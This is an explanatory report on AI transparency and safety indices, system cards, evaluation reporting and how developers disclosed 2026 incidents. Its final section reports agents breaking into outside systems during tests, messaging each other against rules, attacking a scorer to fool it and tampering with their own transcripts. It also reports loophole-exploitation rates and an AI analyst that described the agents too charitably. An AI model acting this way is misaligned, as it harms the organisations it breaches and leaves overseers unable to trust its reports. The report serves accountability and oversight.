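A company can raise its transparency score by writing more, without making any model safer. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend considerably on the effort a company puts in, and that almost every answer from IBM copies the format of the examples they had supplied. A company also earns the point if it says it lacks the information and names the supplier that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used. On the indicator for risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a company would hold a model back, a company earns as much credit for publishing lax thresholds as for publishing strict ones.

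Wan and colleagues reply, in effect, that they never set out to measure safety. They value transparency because it helps others govern companies and reduce harm, and they have responded to empty disclosures by tightening the indicators. For example, a company that claims outsiders can reproduce its risk tests must now publish the code and prompts, which only IBM has done.

This reply works well for some indicators. Publishing the code for a risk test is a demanding disclosure, because outsiders can run the test and show that the company was wrong. An organisation chart gives them much less to check. The total counts both equally, so a reader can tell from IBM's 95 points that it discloses a great deal, but not how much of that anyone could verify or whether its models are safe.

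The safety index should be less open to this objection, because it includes models' results on safety benchmarks and experts' judgments of quality. But the experts also rely heavily on documents. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, yet its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. The institute praises the new framework as comparatively detailed but also tells Anthropic to restore the promise. The panel seems to have given the extra detail more weight than the dropped promise, though some of the rise may be chance because there are so few graders.

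Testing the models directly avoids relying on company documents, but it doesn't produce a simple ranking either. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by the startup Gray Swan. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited loopholes to score well without properly doing the task in 62.8% of cases, one of the worst results reported. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the hardest to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it was reading. Such tests can't show whether a company protects its whistleblowers or would delay a dangerous release, so they complement document-based scores but can't replace them.

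### Who has used the scores

The clearest effect has been on the companies themselves. Wan and colleagues report that companies developed internal processes to answer the 2024 transparency index, and they credit the index with new disclosures about the protection of model weights. Eight of the 13 companies earned the point for this in 2025. The study of the White House commitments had found adequate evidence at only a minority of signatories, but the two studies cover different companies and measure different things, so the improvement is probably smaller than it looks.

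The share of contacted companies that agreed to send reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). One that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers scored six companies that sent no report but left out ten others, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Refusing can therefore benefit a company, because a reader of the ranking may not notice that it is missing, whereas Grossman's buyer would assume the worst about it.

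The safety index has had a better response to its survey. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) announced that five leading companies had taken part for the first time that winter. Five answered again in 2026. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, so this suggests that some companies care about their grade, but not that they have changed anything else to improve it.

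Wan and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act, drew on the first edition of the transparency index. This is their own account of their influence, but it is plausible, partly because some of the researchers also help to make policy. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, helped to write the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. EU policy has also influenced the index, as the researchers aligned their 2025 indicators on training data with a template from the EU's AI Office.

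Wan and colleagues also hope that investors and customers will use the index, but the uses they describe are by companies, legislators and the press. The scores offer indirect evidence that business customers want this kind of information. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask how the developer made it, and IBM advertises its models on this basis. However, Amazon, like IBM, is one of the four, and it scored only 39.

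The largest frontier developers seem to face weaker pressure. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a high one. Even embarrassment has a limited effect, since xAI scored 14 on transparency and its safety grade then fell to an F the following summer.

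## System cards: what developers report about their own model evaluations

The transparency index and the safety index rely heavily on system cards, in which developers report their own tests of their models. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 as "model cards", which were meant to describe a model's intended uses and report how well it performed for different groups of people. Cards for the most capable models now also cover weapons, hacking and the risk that a model acts against its developer's wishes. Readers have to judge most of these claims without access to the tests.

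### What one card claims

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, begins with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has two thresholds for these weapons, which it explained three weeks earlier in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

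The main evidence is a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 performed only modestly differently across the tests and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. The conclusion therefore depends on Anthropic's earlier judgement of that model, which the company said it held "with some uncertainty". To check the conclusion, a reader would need the score on each test, a description of the weaknesses and, above all, the result that would have led Anthropic to the opposite one.

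Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the new system card, quotes a description of an exercise in which people worked on demanding scientific tasks with the model's help. One task involved bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

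These results are informative, and some count against the model. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not reach CB-2, but he wants Anthropic to say what kind of higher number would have changed its conclusion. The estimate nearly doubled in seven weeks, and without a stated limit, readers can't tell whether 15 days is close to it.

Anthropic's claim about AI research is harder to check. It said that Opus 5.5 was far from being able to substitute for the company's scientists and engineers, and that internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. An outsider would need Anthropic's internal records to verify this, and an estimate of how fast the same people would have worked without AI.

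Outside testing can help, and Anthropic reported that such tests supported its conclusion. But in November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Mowshowitz argues that, given this estimate, Anthropic could not say with confidence that Mythos 5.2 was below its threshold. METR's estimate concerned a different internal model, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close in ability. An estimate of 1.9 doesn't show that the pace has doubled, but it makes a doubling hard to rule out with confidence.

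For the risk that a model's own behaviour causes a catastrophe, the Opus 5.5 card refers readers to Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). The report bases its argument on a series of claims, for example that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. It also lists limitations, including that models may notice they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes. Anthropic rates the risk as "low", a change from "very low" that it made after incidents during cybersecurity tests. The change shows that Anthropic became less confident, but these labels do not show by how much.

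The card also reports results that a company concerned only with its image would have left out. When tested as an agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer), Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic tested. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products, so they show how much depends on those safeguards. In longer conversations, the model did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

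These admissions make the card more credible, but they don't rule out selective disclosure. For example, Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 matched or beat two earlier models on every cybersecurity test reported in the card. As in Milgrom's example of the salesman, a reader would also need to know how many tests Anthropic ran.

OpenAI organises its cards differently. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, has separate sections on users under 18, health questions, hallucinations and whether a model obeys restrictions. Both companies report on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. But each chooses its own tests, so readers can't directly compare their results. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the documents into trading cards to help people compare them and find gaps, which suggests the originals are hard to use.

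### Little on social impact

Dangerous capabilities get far more attention in these summaries than pollution or working conditions. To measure what developers report about social effects, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers released with their models against 248 sources published later. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 came from developers, and 20 contained developers' results for both their own and other companies' models. The paper's summary nevertheless calls all 248 third-party sources.

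The researchers scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A report got 0 if it contained no evaluation of the topic and 1 for a vague mention, such as "we check for bias". It got 2 for a concrete result with too little detail about the method, and 3 if a reader could understand how the developer obtained the result. For environmental and financial costs, a report could get 1 for naming the hardware and running time, because outsiders can use these to make a rough estimate.

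Sixteen volunteers did the scoring. When two people independently scored the same item, as happened for 390 items, they gave the same score 85% of the time. The scores measure how much a developer explained about its test, not how good the test was.

Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The published scores for the 186 release reports average 0.56, so the 0.77 appears to also include evaluations that developers published after release.

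The comparison's design also favours third parties. A developer's report gets a zero for every topic it leaves out, while an outside paper is included only if it evaluates one of the topics. The table therefore distinguishes between leaving a topic out and covering it in little detail. The last column shows each topic's total score divided by the number of reports that covered it.

| Topic | Release reports with nothing on it | Average score of the reports that cover it (0 to 3) |
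|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 2.1 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1.8 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 2.0 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 1.6 |
| Privacy | 83% | 1.6 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 1.2 |
| Labour for data and content moderation | 92% | 1.5 |

Leaving out the zeros raises the average across all topics from 0.56 to about 1.7. Outside researchers still give more detail, but more than half of the gap comes from topics that developers don't mention.

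Some of these gaps are easier for outsiders to fill than others. Anyone with access to a model can test it for bias, but only the developer knows how many people labelled the training data, what it paid them and how much disturbing material they had to read. Reuel and colleagues found no third-party evaluations of this kind of labour.

Reporting on environmental costs has fallen most clearly, from an average score of 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Quarterly averages depend on which companies released models, and some quarters had only a few, so comparisons within one company are better evidence. Meta published detailed bias evaluations for OPT and the first two Llama models, but mentioned such evaluations only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

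The evidence of a general decline in bias reporting is weaker. The average score for bias rose from 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024 to 1.09 a year later. The data end there, so they can't show whether the 2026 cards are better.

Some evaluations appear only after many customers have already chosen a model. OpenAI published a fairness evaluation of GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing it, and environmental figures for Gemini 2.0 and Mistral Large appeared six to eighteen months after those models were released.

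### Why developers leave things out

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people about the gaps. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two for universities and one for a civil society organisation, although the paper describes them as representatives of model developers. The researchers found the interviewees partly through personal contacts, so the answers suggest possible motives but can't show how common those motives are.

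One company employee said "the environment has become a touchy subject", and that companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Another said their company considered bias but played it down in the current political climate. This person added that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell the product, affect business results or satisfy a regulator. Sensitive content gets more attention because a chatbot that produces hate speech embarrasses the company that sells it.

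Other obstacles are practical. A developer needs to know where its data centre is to convert energy use into carbon emissions, but one interviewee said some suppliers won't even reveal the postcode. Good tests may also be missing. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and found none for several social and ethical risks. Few of the evaluations covered anything other than text, and most ignored the setting in which people would use the system.

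A lack of methods may therefore explain much of the silence on privacy and labour, but not the silence on environmental costs, which several developers used to report in detail.

### Risks on the card and harms in the news

Developers can also describe the wrong risks, and many describe none. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share models. Only 14% had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had not filled in the template. Of all the risk sections, 96% were exact copies of others.

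The researchers used a language model to extract and classify 37,401 mentions of risks from the cards, then compared them with 869 events in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm. Malicious use made up 4% of the mentions but 22% of the incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Developers wrote much more about bias and toxic content (44% of mentions, 27% of incidents) and technical failures (37% of mentions, 24% of incidents).

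Developers can more easily notice faults that appear when they test a model than foresee how a fraudster will use it. Even a relevant warning may be too vague to use. One card for a video model listed the risk "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to anything from a romance scam to a fake political speech.

The two sets of percentages don't measure quite the same thing. The comparison included copied risk sections, so one popular text could count many times. The incident database depends on what journalists cover. Most of the cards also describe small or adapted models, and the developer of a program that sorts customer reviews has little reason to warn about deepfakes. The study is therefore better evidence about model cards in general than about those of OpenAI or Anthropic, which test for misuse.

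### One model, two scores

Two developers may report the same risk in detail and still give figures that readers can't compare, because scores can depend on how a test is set up. In ARC-AGI-3, for example, a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7% with one set-up and 99.9% with the other.

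The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes the puzzles to the model and manages its memory. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company. The higher score came from a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The higher score may be a better guide to what a customer with OpenAI's tools can do, but only the lower one supports a comparison with other companies' models. A card that gave 99.9% without describing the harness would mislead anyone who compared it with a rival's standard score.

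A change in how evaluators count cheating can affect results even more. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how many hours the task takes a skilled human. In June 2026, it published estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol that ranged from 11 hours, if runs in which the model cheated (for example, by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) count as failures, to more than 270 hours if they count as successes.

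To see how this could change the result so much, suppose a model's chance of success *p* falls as the task length *t* grows. METR fits a curve of roughly this form, where *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply the chance falls:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b \,\log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

When *t* equals *h*, both sides are zero and the chance of success is 50%. In an invented example, *b* is 0.5 and the model honestly completes 45% of the 16-hour tasks, which gives it a horizon of about 12 hours. If cheating raises that share to 80% and those runs count as successes, the horizon rises to about 109 hours. The success rate has less than doubled, but the horizon has grown ninefold because the curve now has to extend far beyond the tasks in the test. METR did not consider its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

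The choice of answer format can also hide a difference between models. OpenAI's card for its o3 model included a virology test on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when asked to pick one correct answer. The test's creators later recommended a harder version, in which a model has to find every correct answer, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling.

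One solution is for an outsider to run the same test on every model, as Gray Swan does with its 25 scenarios for loophole-seeking. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*, GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes in 0.8% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. These figures are comparable in a way that figures from the three companies' own system cards would not be.

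### Thresholds with similar names

Companies also summarise their results by saying whether a model has crossed a safety threshold. These summaries look easier to compare than scores. The table lists Anthropic's two thresholds alongside OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry (Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version) and a threshold from Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025 version).

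| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it helps them do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Someone with a basic technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat, with meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021 |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Someone with a basic technical background | Make a known weapon |
| Google, CBRN uplift 1 | Someone with few resources | Become substantially more able to cause mass casualties |
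| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works without human help | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole production of a regulated or new biological threat |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Someone who lacks rare expert talent | Develop a new weapon |

Within each company's scale, Critical is worse than High and CB-2 is worse than CB-1. High and CB-1 roughly match, because both concern a person with basic training and a known weapon. Google's threshold is similar but refers to the user's resources and the scale of the harm. A model that helped a poorly funded expert kill many people might cross Google's threshold without crossing the other two.

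OpenAI's Critical threshold and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold can't be ranked against each other. A model that could run an automated laboratory and produce a known, regulated virus without human help would be Critical, but it might not reach CB-2, which concerns new weapons. A model that could replace a missing specialist in a team of non-experts without giving an expert much help could meet Anthropic's definition but not OpenAI's.

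OpenAI uses High and Critical for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement too, so a statement that a model is "High" means little unless it names the risk area. Definitions also change over time. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists new thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons since the previous report. A reader comparing "below the threshold" in two cards has to check that the threshold stayed the same, even if both cards come from Anthropic.

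### A checklist for results and a form for tests

Two proposals would give readers more of the details they need. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. It was developed in consultation with 23 experts and has 28 criteria in six groups. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders, so at most 23 apply to one test. The last column below shows which criteria cover information that a developer might have good reason to keep secret.

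| Group | What the report should give | Possible reason for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The threat the test concerns, the results that would raise or remove concern, and a sample question with an answer | Misuse or contamination, for the sample question |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how the grading criteria arose, who or what graded the answers and how far graders agreed | Usually none |
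| Elicitation, meaning the effort to get the model's best performance | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on and the techniques used | Misuse or trade secrets, for the techniques |
| Model performance | Average or best scores, margins of error, number of runs and results under other conditions | Usually none |
| Comparison | Human scores and how the testers found the people, or another point of comparison | Usually none |
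| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, predictions, time allowed for review and any disagreements | Usually none, though fixed conditions can be hard to set |

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of the three analysts usually scored each test separately, then all three discussed the results and asked the companies to comment. All three analysts had helped write the STREAM standard, which did not exist when the companies published their reports.

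Taken together, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, but the reporting on individual tests met far fewer. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. These companies were among the most open at the time, as some others had published too little for a useful comparison.

The three reports all used some version of the virology test but omitted different facts about it. Google gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. Reed and colleagues added human scores to all six of Google's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. Readers could not have learned this from Google's comparison with its own older models. The comparison with experts was imperfect,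 however, because they had taken the harder version of the virology test.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of the elicitation or the specific conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic described one test as 33 private questions on biological weapons, without showing whether they required simple facts or difficult planning. Mowshowitz noticed that a card from November 2026, more than a year later, also omitted the conditions that would have changed the company's conclusion.

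Like the transparency index, STREAM rewards a full description even of poor work. It also covers only benchmarks, not red-teaming or experiments in which people attempt a task with and without AI. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed, and recommended repeating the exercise for newer models.

Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, propose a form that describes the test rather than a model's result. Its 27 questions fall into five sections:

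- **Context:** who created the test, when and for what purpose.
- **Scope:** which abilities or risks it measures, and whether it uses text, images or something else.
- **Structure:** where the questions and correct answers come from, how many there are and whether they change over time.
- **Method:** who or what judges the answers, what access to the model the test needs and each step of the procedure.
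- **Alignment:** how the creators checked that the test measures what they claim, how stable the results are and what its known limitations are.

A test needs only one factsheet, which many system cards can cite. A reader could then see how the virology test's creators intended it to be run and notice that a developer had used an easier version. But developers would still have to report how they ran each test, since a factsheet for ARC-AGI-3 would not show which harness had produced a score of 99.9%.

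Bordes and colleagues at Meta filled in the form for three well-known benchmarks but did not score any company's system card. A completed form can still confuse readers. For example, the factsheet for MT-Bench, a test of conversation, lists 80 questions but calls the design "dynamic" and describes a continuously updated arena. That description seems to fit Chatbot Arena instead, a related project in which users keep adding new conversations.

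*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer framework, draws on 52 papers about evaluation practice and on interviews with 12 people at nine organisations about which items were essential and which were merely useful. That distinction could help with long forms, because a developer short of time will otherwise fill in the easiest fields first.

### Reasons for withholding detail

Developers have three legitimate reasons to leave out some of what STREAM requests. The details could help someone misuse a model, reveal trade secrets, or contaminate a test by letting its questions end up in training data, where later models can memorise the answers. Reed and colleagues suggest these as likely explanations for the gaps they found, though the companies did not necessarily give these reasons themselves.

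The risk of misuse is a reason to withhold questions about making weapons and some techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, which attackers might also use. Those techniques can also be commercially valuable. Contamination is a good reason not to publish a whole test, but publishing a single sample question does little damage. A developer can also black out the name of a dangerous virus, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of biological threats.

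If a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer show it to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report. STREAM then treats the item as disclosed. This resembles assurance on a sustainability report, and has the same weakness if the developer can choose the reviewer and what the reviewer sees.

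None of the three reasons explains why a developer would leave out the number of questions in a test, the margin of error, the human score, or whether graders agreed. They also don't explain leaving out carbon emissions altogether, although a supplier's secrecy may prevent an exact figure. Data labellers' pay and working conditions might interest competitors, but publishing them would not help anyone build a weapon or cheat on a test.

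It is harder for a company to state in advance what would change its conclusion, because evaluation methods are still developing and the company may reasonably want to weigh all the evidence together instead of tying itself to one score. Reed and colleagues therefore ask companies only to publish, in advance, an indicative set of results that would suggest a substantially higher risk. A company could still depart from this set, but readers would know that it had and could ask why.

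## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who reported what, and when

A system card describes tests that went more or less as the developer planned. In several 2026 tests that did not go as planned, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' systems without permission. Some of those organisations never noticed, so the public could learn of those cases only if the developer chose to report them.

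### Who spoke first

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

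On 18 June another OpenAI agent, which was researching public spending on medicine, got around the blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made this public on 24 September. OpenAI told the magazine Information Age that the information the agent accessed included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no sign of access to patient records (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

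On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests that should have had no internet connection. On 9 September, Anthropic added a fourth case, from January. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, reported another incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access for this test and then took unauthorised actions online.

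Much less is known about the cases at the other two companies, Google and Meta. A Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Google confirmed the case in September, after a press report. Meta disclosed its case on 5 August.

| Case | Event | Company knew | Made public | Who spoke first | Outside check |
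|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | The victim | In part, by outside researchers |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 24 September | The Australian government | Australia opened a forensic investigation |
| Three cases (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | METR agreed to investigate |
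| Fourth case (Anthropic) | January | August or early September | 9 September | Anthropic | METR agreed to investigate |
| AISI test (Anthropic) | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August | AISI | AISI ran the test itself |
| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | 5 August | Meta | Unknown |
| Google | May | Unknown | September | The press | Unknown |

Hugging Face's announcement prompted many of the other disclosures. OpenAI found the Medicare case while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic began searching its own records two days after OpenAI came forward. By the time Anthropic published, it had reached two of its three victims, and neither had detected anything. If Hugging Face had also missed its intruder, several of these cases might still be secret, although OpenAI might have traced the attack anyway because its own monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July.

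The order of disclosure can also make a later incident look like the first. bzh.life describes Google's case as the first known case of a model under test getting into real systems by itself. Anthropic's fourth case happened at least three months earlier but took eight months to become public.

The next table counts the days. Where a company gave only a month, the range covers every possible date.

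| Case | From event to company's knowledge | From knowledge to telling the victim | From event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (from 11 July) | 9 days | Same day | 5 days |
| Medicare portal | Up to 55 days | At least 29 days | 98 days |
| Anthropic, earliest of the three | 85–114 days | 3 days | 91–120 days |
| Anthropic, fourth case | 182–251 days | Unknown | 221–251 days |
| AISI test | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
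| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google | Unknown | Unknown | 93–152 days |

Most of the delay in disclosing Anthropic's first three cases came before anyone at the company looked for them. Anthropic published within six days of finding them. If it had reviewed its test records every month, the public would probably have known about the cases by early summer.

### Alarms and an unread inbox

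OpenAI had warning signs well before 20 July. In its August report on the Hugging Face attack, the company says that in late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test that later led to the attack. The on-call team advised that the test could continue. After a second alarm on 5 July, staff took the compromised system offline, but cybersecurity tests resumed two days later. The attack began on 11 July.

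OpenAI admits that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with those signals. The admission is believable because it makes OpenAI look worse. OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see how significant the agents' messages were. A rule requiring companies to report within a few days of "knowing" would be hard to apply here, because someone at OpenAI knew something on at least four different dates.

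The Medicare delay is easier to judge. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that OpenAI had logged the case internally by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI told the government on 10 September. It said it wanted to send a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a blog that collects press reports on the case. OpenAI eventually sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox.

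Officials also lost time. Someone read the email on 11 September, but the agency that received it told Australia's cyber-intelligence service only on 15 September and asked OpenAI for details only on 22 September. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that month and said Altman did not mention the breach. OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

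### Two companies' accounts compared

OpenAI and Anthropic have published the fullest accounts, and both go well beyond a press release.

| | OpenAI, 26 August | Anthropic, 30 July and 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The Hugging Face attack and related events from May | First 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, later about 481 million transcripts of many kinds |
| Main numbers | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories | Four cases in seven runs; in one, 15 outside systems installed a malicious software package |
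| Causes | Tasks that were impossible by mistake, a model trained to persist, software flaws nobody knew of, and controls that were too weak | In July, a wrongly configured test; in September, also biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| Remedies | Stronger isolation, monitoring of models' reasoning, more alignment training, central incident response | Live monitoring, tests for the behaviour before release, requirements for outside suppliers of tests |
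| Omissions | The exact prompt, the agents' actual messages, the name of one affected organisation | The victims' names and most of the transcripts |

OpenAI's report runs to 37 pages and dates most events to the day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's own account, which included code and evidence from the company's systems. OpenAI's report also had a narrow subject. OpenAI had known about the Medicare case for two weeks when it published the report, and Australia had not yet heard about the case.

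Anthropic's first report was quicker and less reliable. In it, Anthropic described the three cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the model's behaviour. Claude had been told in the test that it had no internet access, and in its written reasoning it described the real systems it found as part of the exercise. Anthropic largely took this reasoning at face value.

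Anthropic withdrew that interpretation six weeks later. Its researchers had rerun the Mythos 5 case from various points and edited the evidence shown to the model. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, and that the company's earlier claims about what Claude believed had been too strong.

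In July, Anthropic had also found it somewhat reassuring that the newest of the three models stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real. In September, Anthropic reported that this may have been luck, because the model continued in most of the reruns. It also reported that Opus 4.7 deleted records and downloaded user data in bulk in one case. In July, it had mentioned stolen credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, but no deletion.

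All these corrections made Anthropic look worse, yet it published them itself, along with the full Mythos 5 transcript so that outsiders could do their own analysis. This is good evidence of honesty, but the corrections also show that a company's first explanation is weak evidence, even when the company is trying to be open. In July Anthropic had listed four ways in which its cases differed from OpenAI's. By September, two of them, the operational cause and the model that stopped, largely no longer held.

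Anthropic published quickly and got the cause partly wrong, while OpenAI waited in the Medicare case and left a government uninformed for a month. Companies can avoid both problems by notifying victims first and explaining the cause later. A victim needs to know within days which system was affected and what the agent took, and a company can usually say that long before it understands why its model acted that way.

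### What outside reviewers found at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine its agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices, where they received about 1,300 agent transcripts and the contents of the agents' improvised message board.

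They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 later took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90% soon joined in.

Wijk and colleagues' most important contribution was to correct the reported motive. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way, and they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. After Hugging Face published its account in July, Fortune (2026) had reported that the agents were looking for answers to the test and may not even have considered this cheating. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that their reasoning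 showed they recognised the attack as unethical and outside the rules.

OpenAI therefore has to do more than hide the answers better. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% managed it in small trials. Companies rely on such transcripts to reconstruct incidents.

The review also gives some information about the prompt, which Forlini noticed was missing from OpenAI's report. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly told agents to use only one intended method and warned that other approaches would fail the test. OpenAI therefore can't blame the attack on a vague prompt.

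The reviewers did not check OpenAI's report, which they had not seen before it came out. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all their data came from the last week. The reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which did not cover whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how far the breach went, or whether OpenAI had investigated it properly. The account of the missed alarms therefore depends on OpenAI's statements, although OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its findings.

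Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the activity. They had far too much material to read themselves, so GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, did most of the analysis. They caught it making errors and describing the agents too charitably, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, a condition that drew criticism. Wijk and colleagues say the redactions did not affect their conclusions, except where noted.

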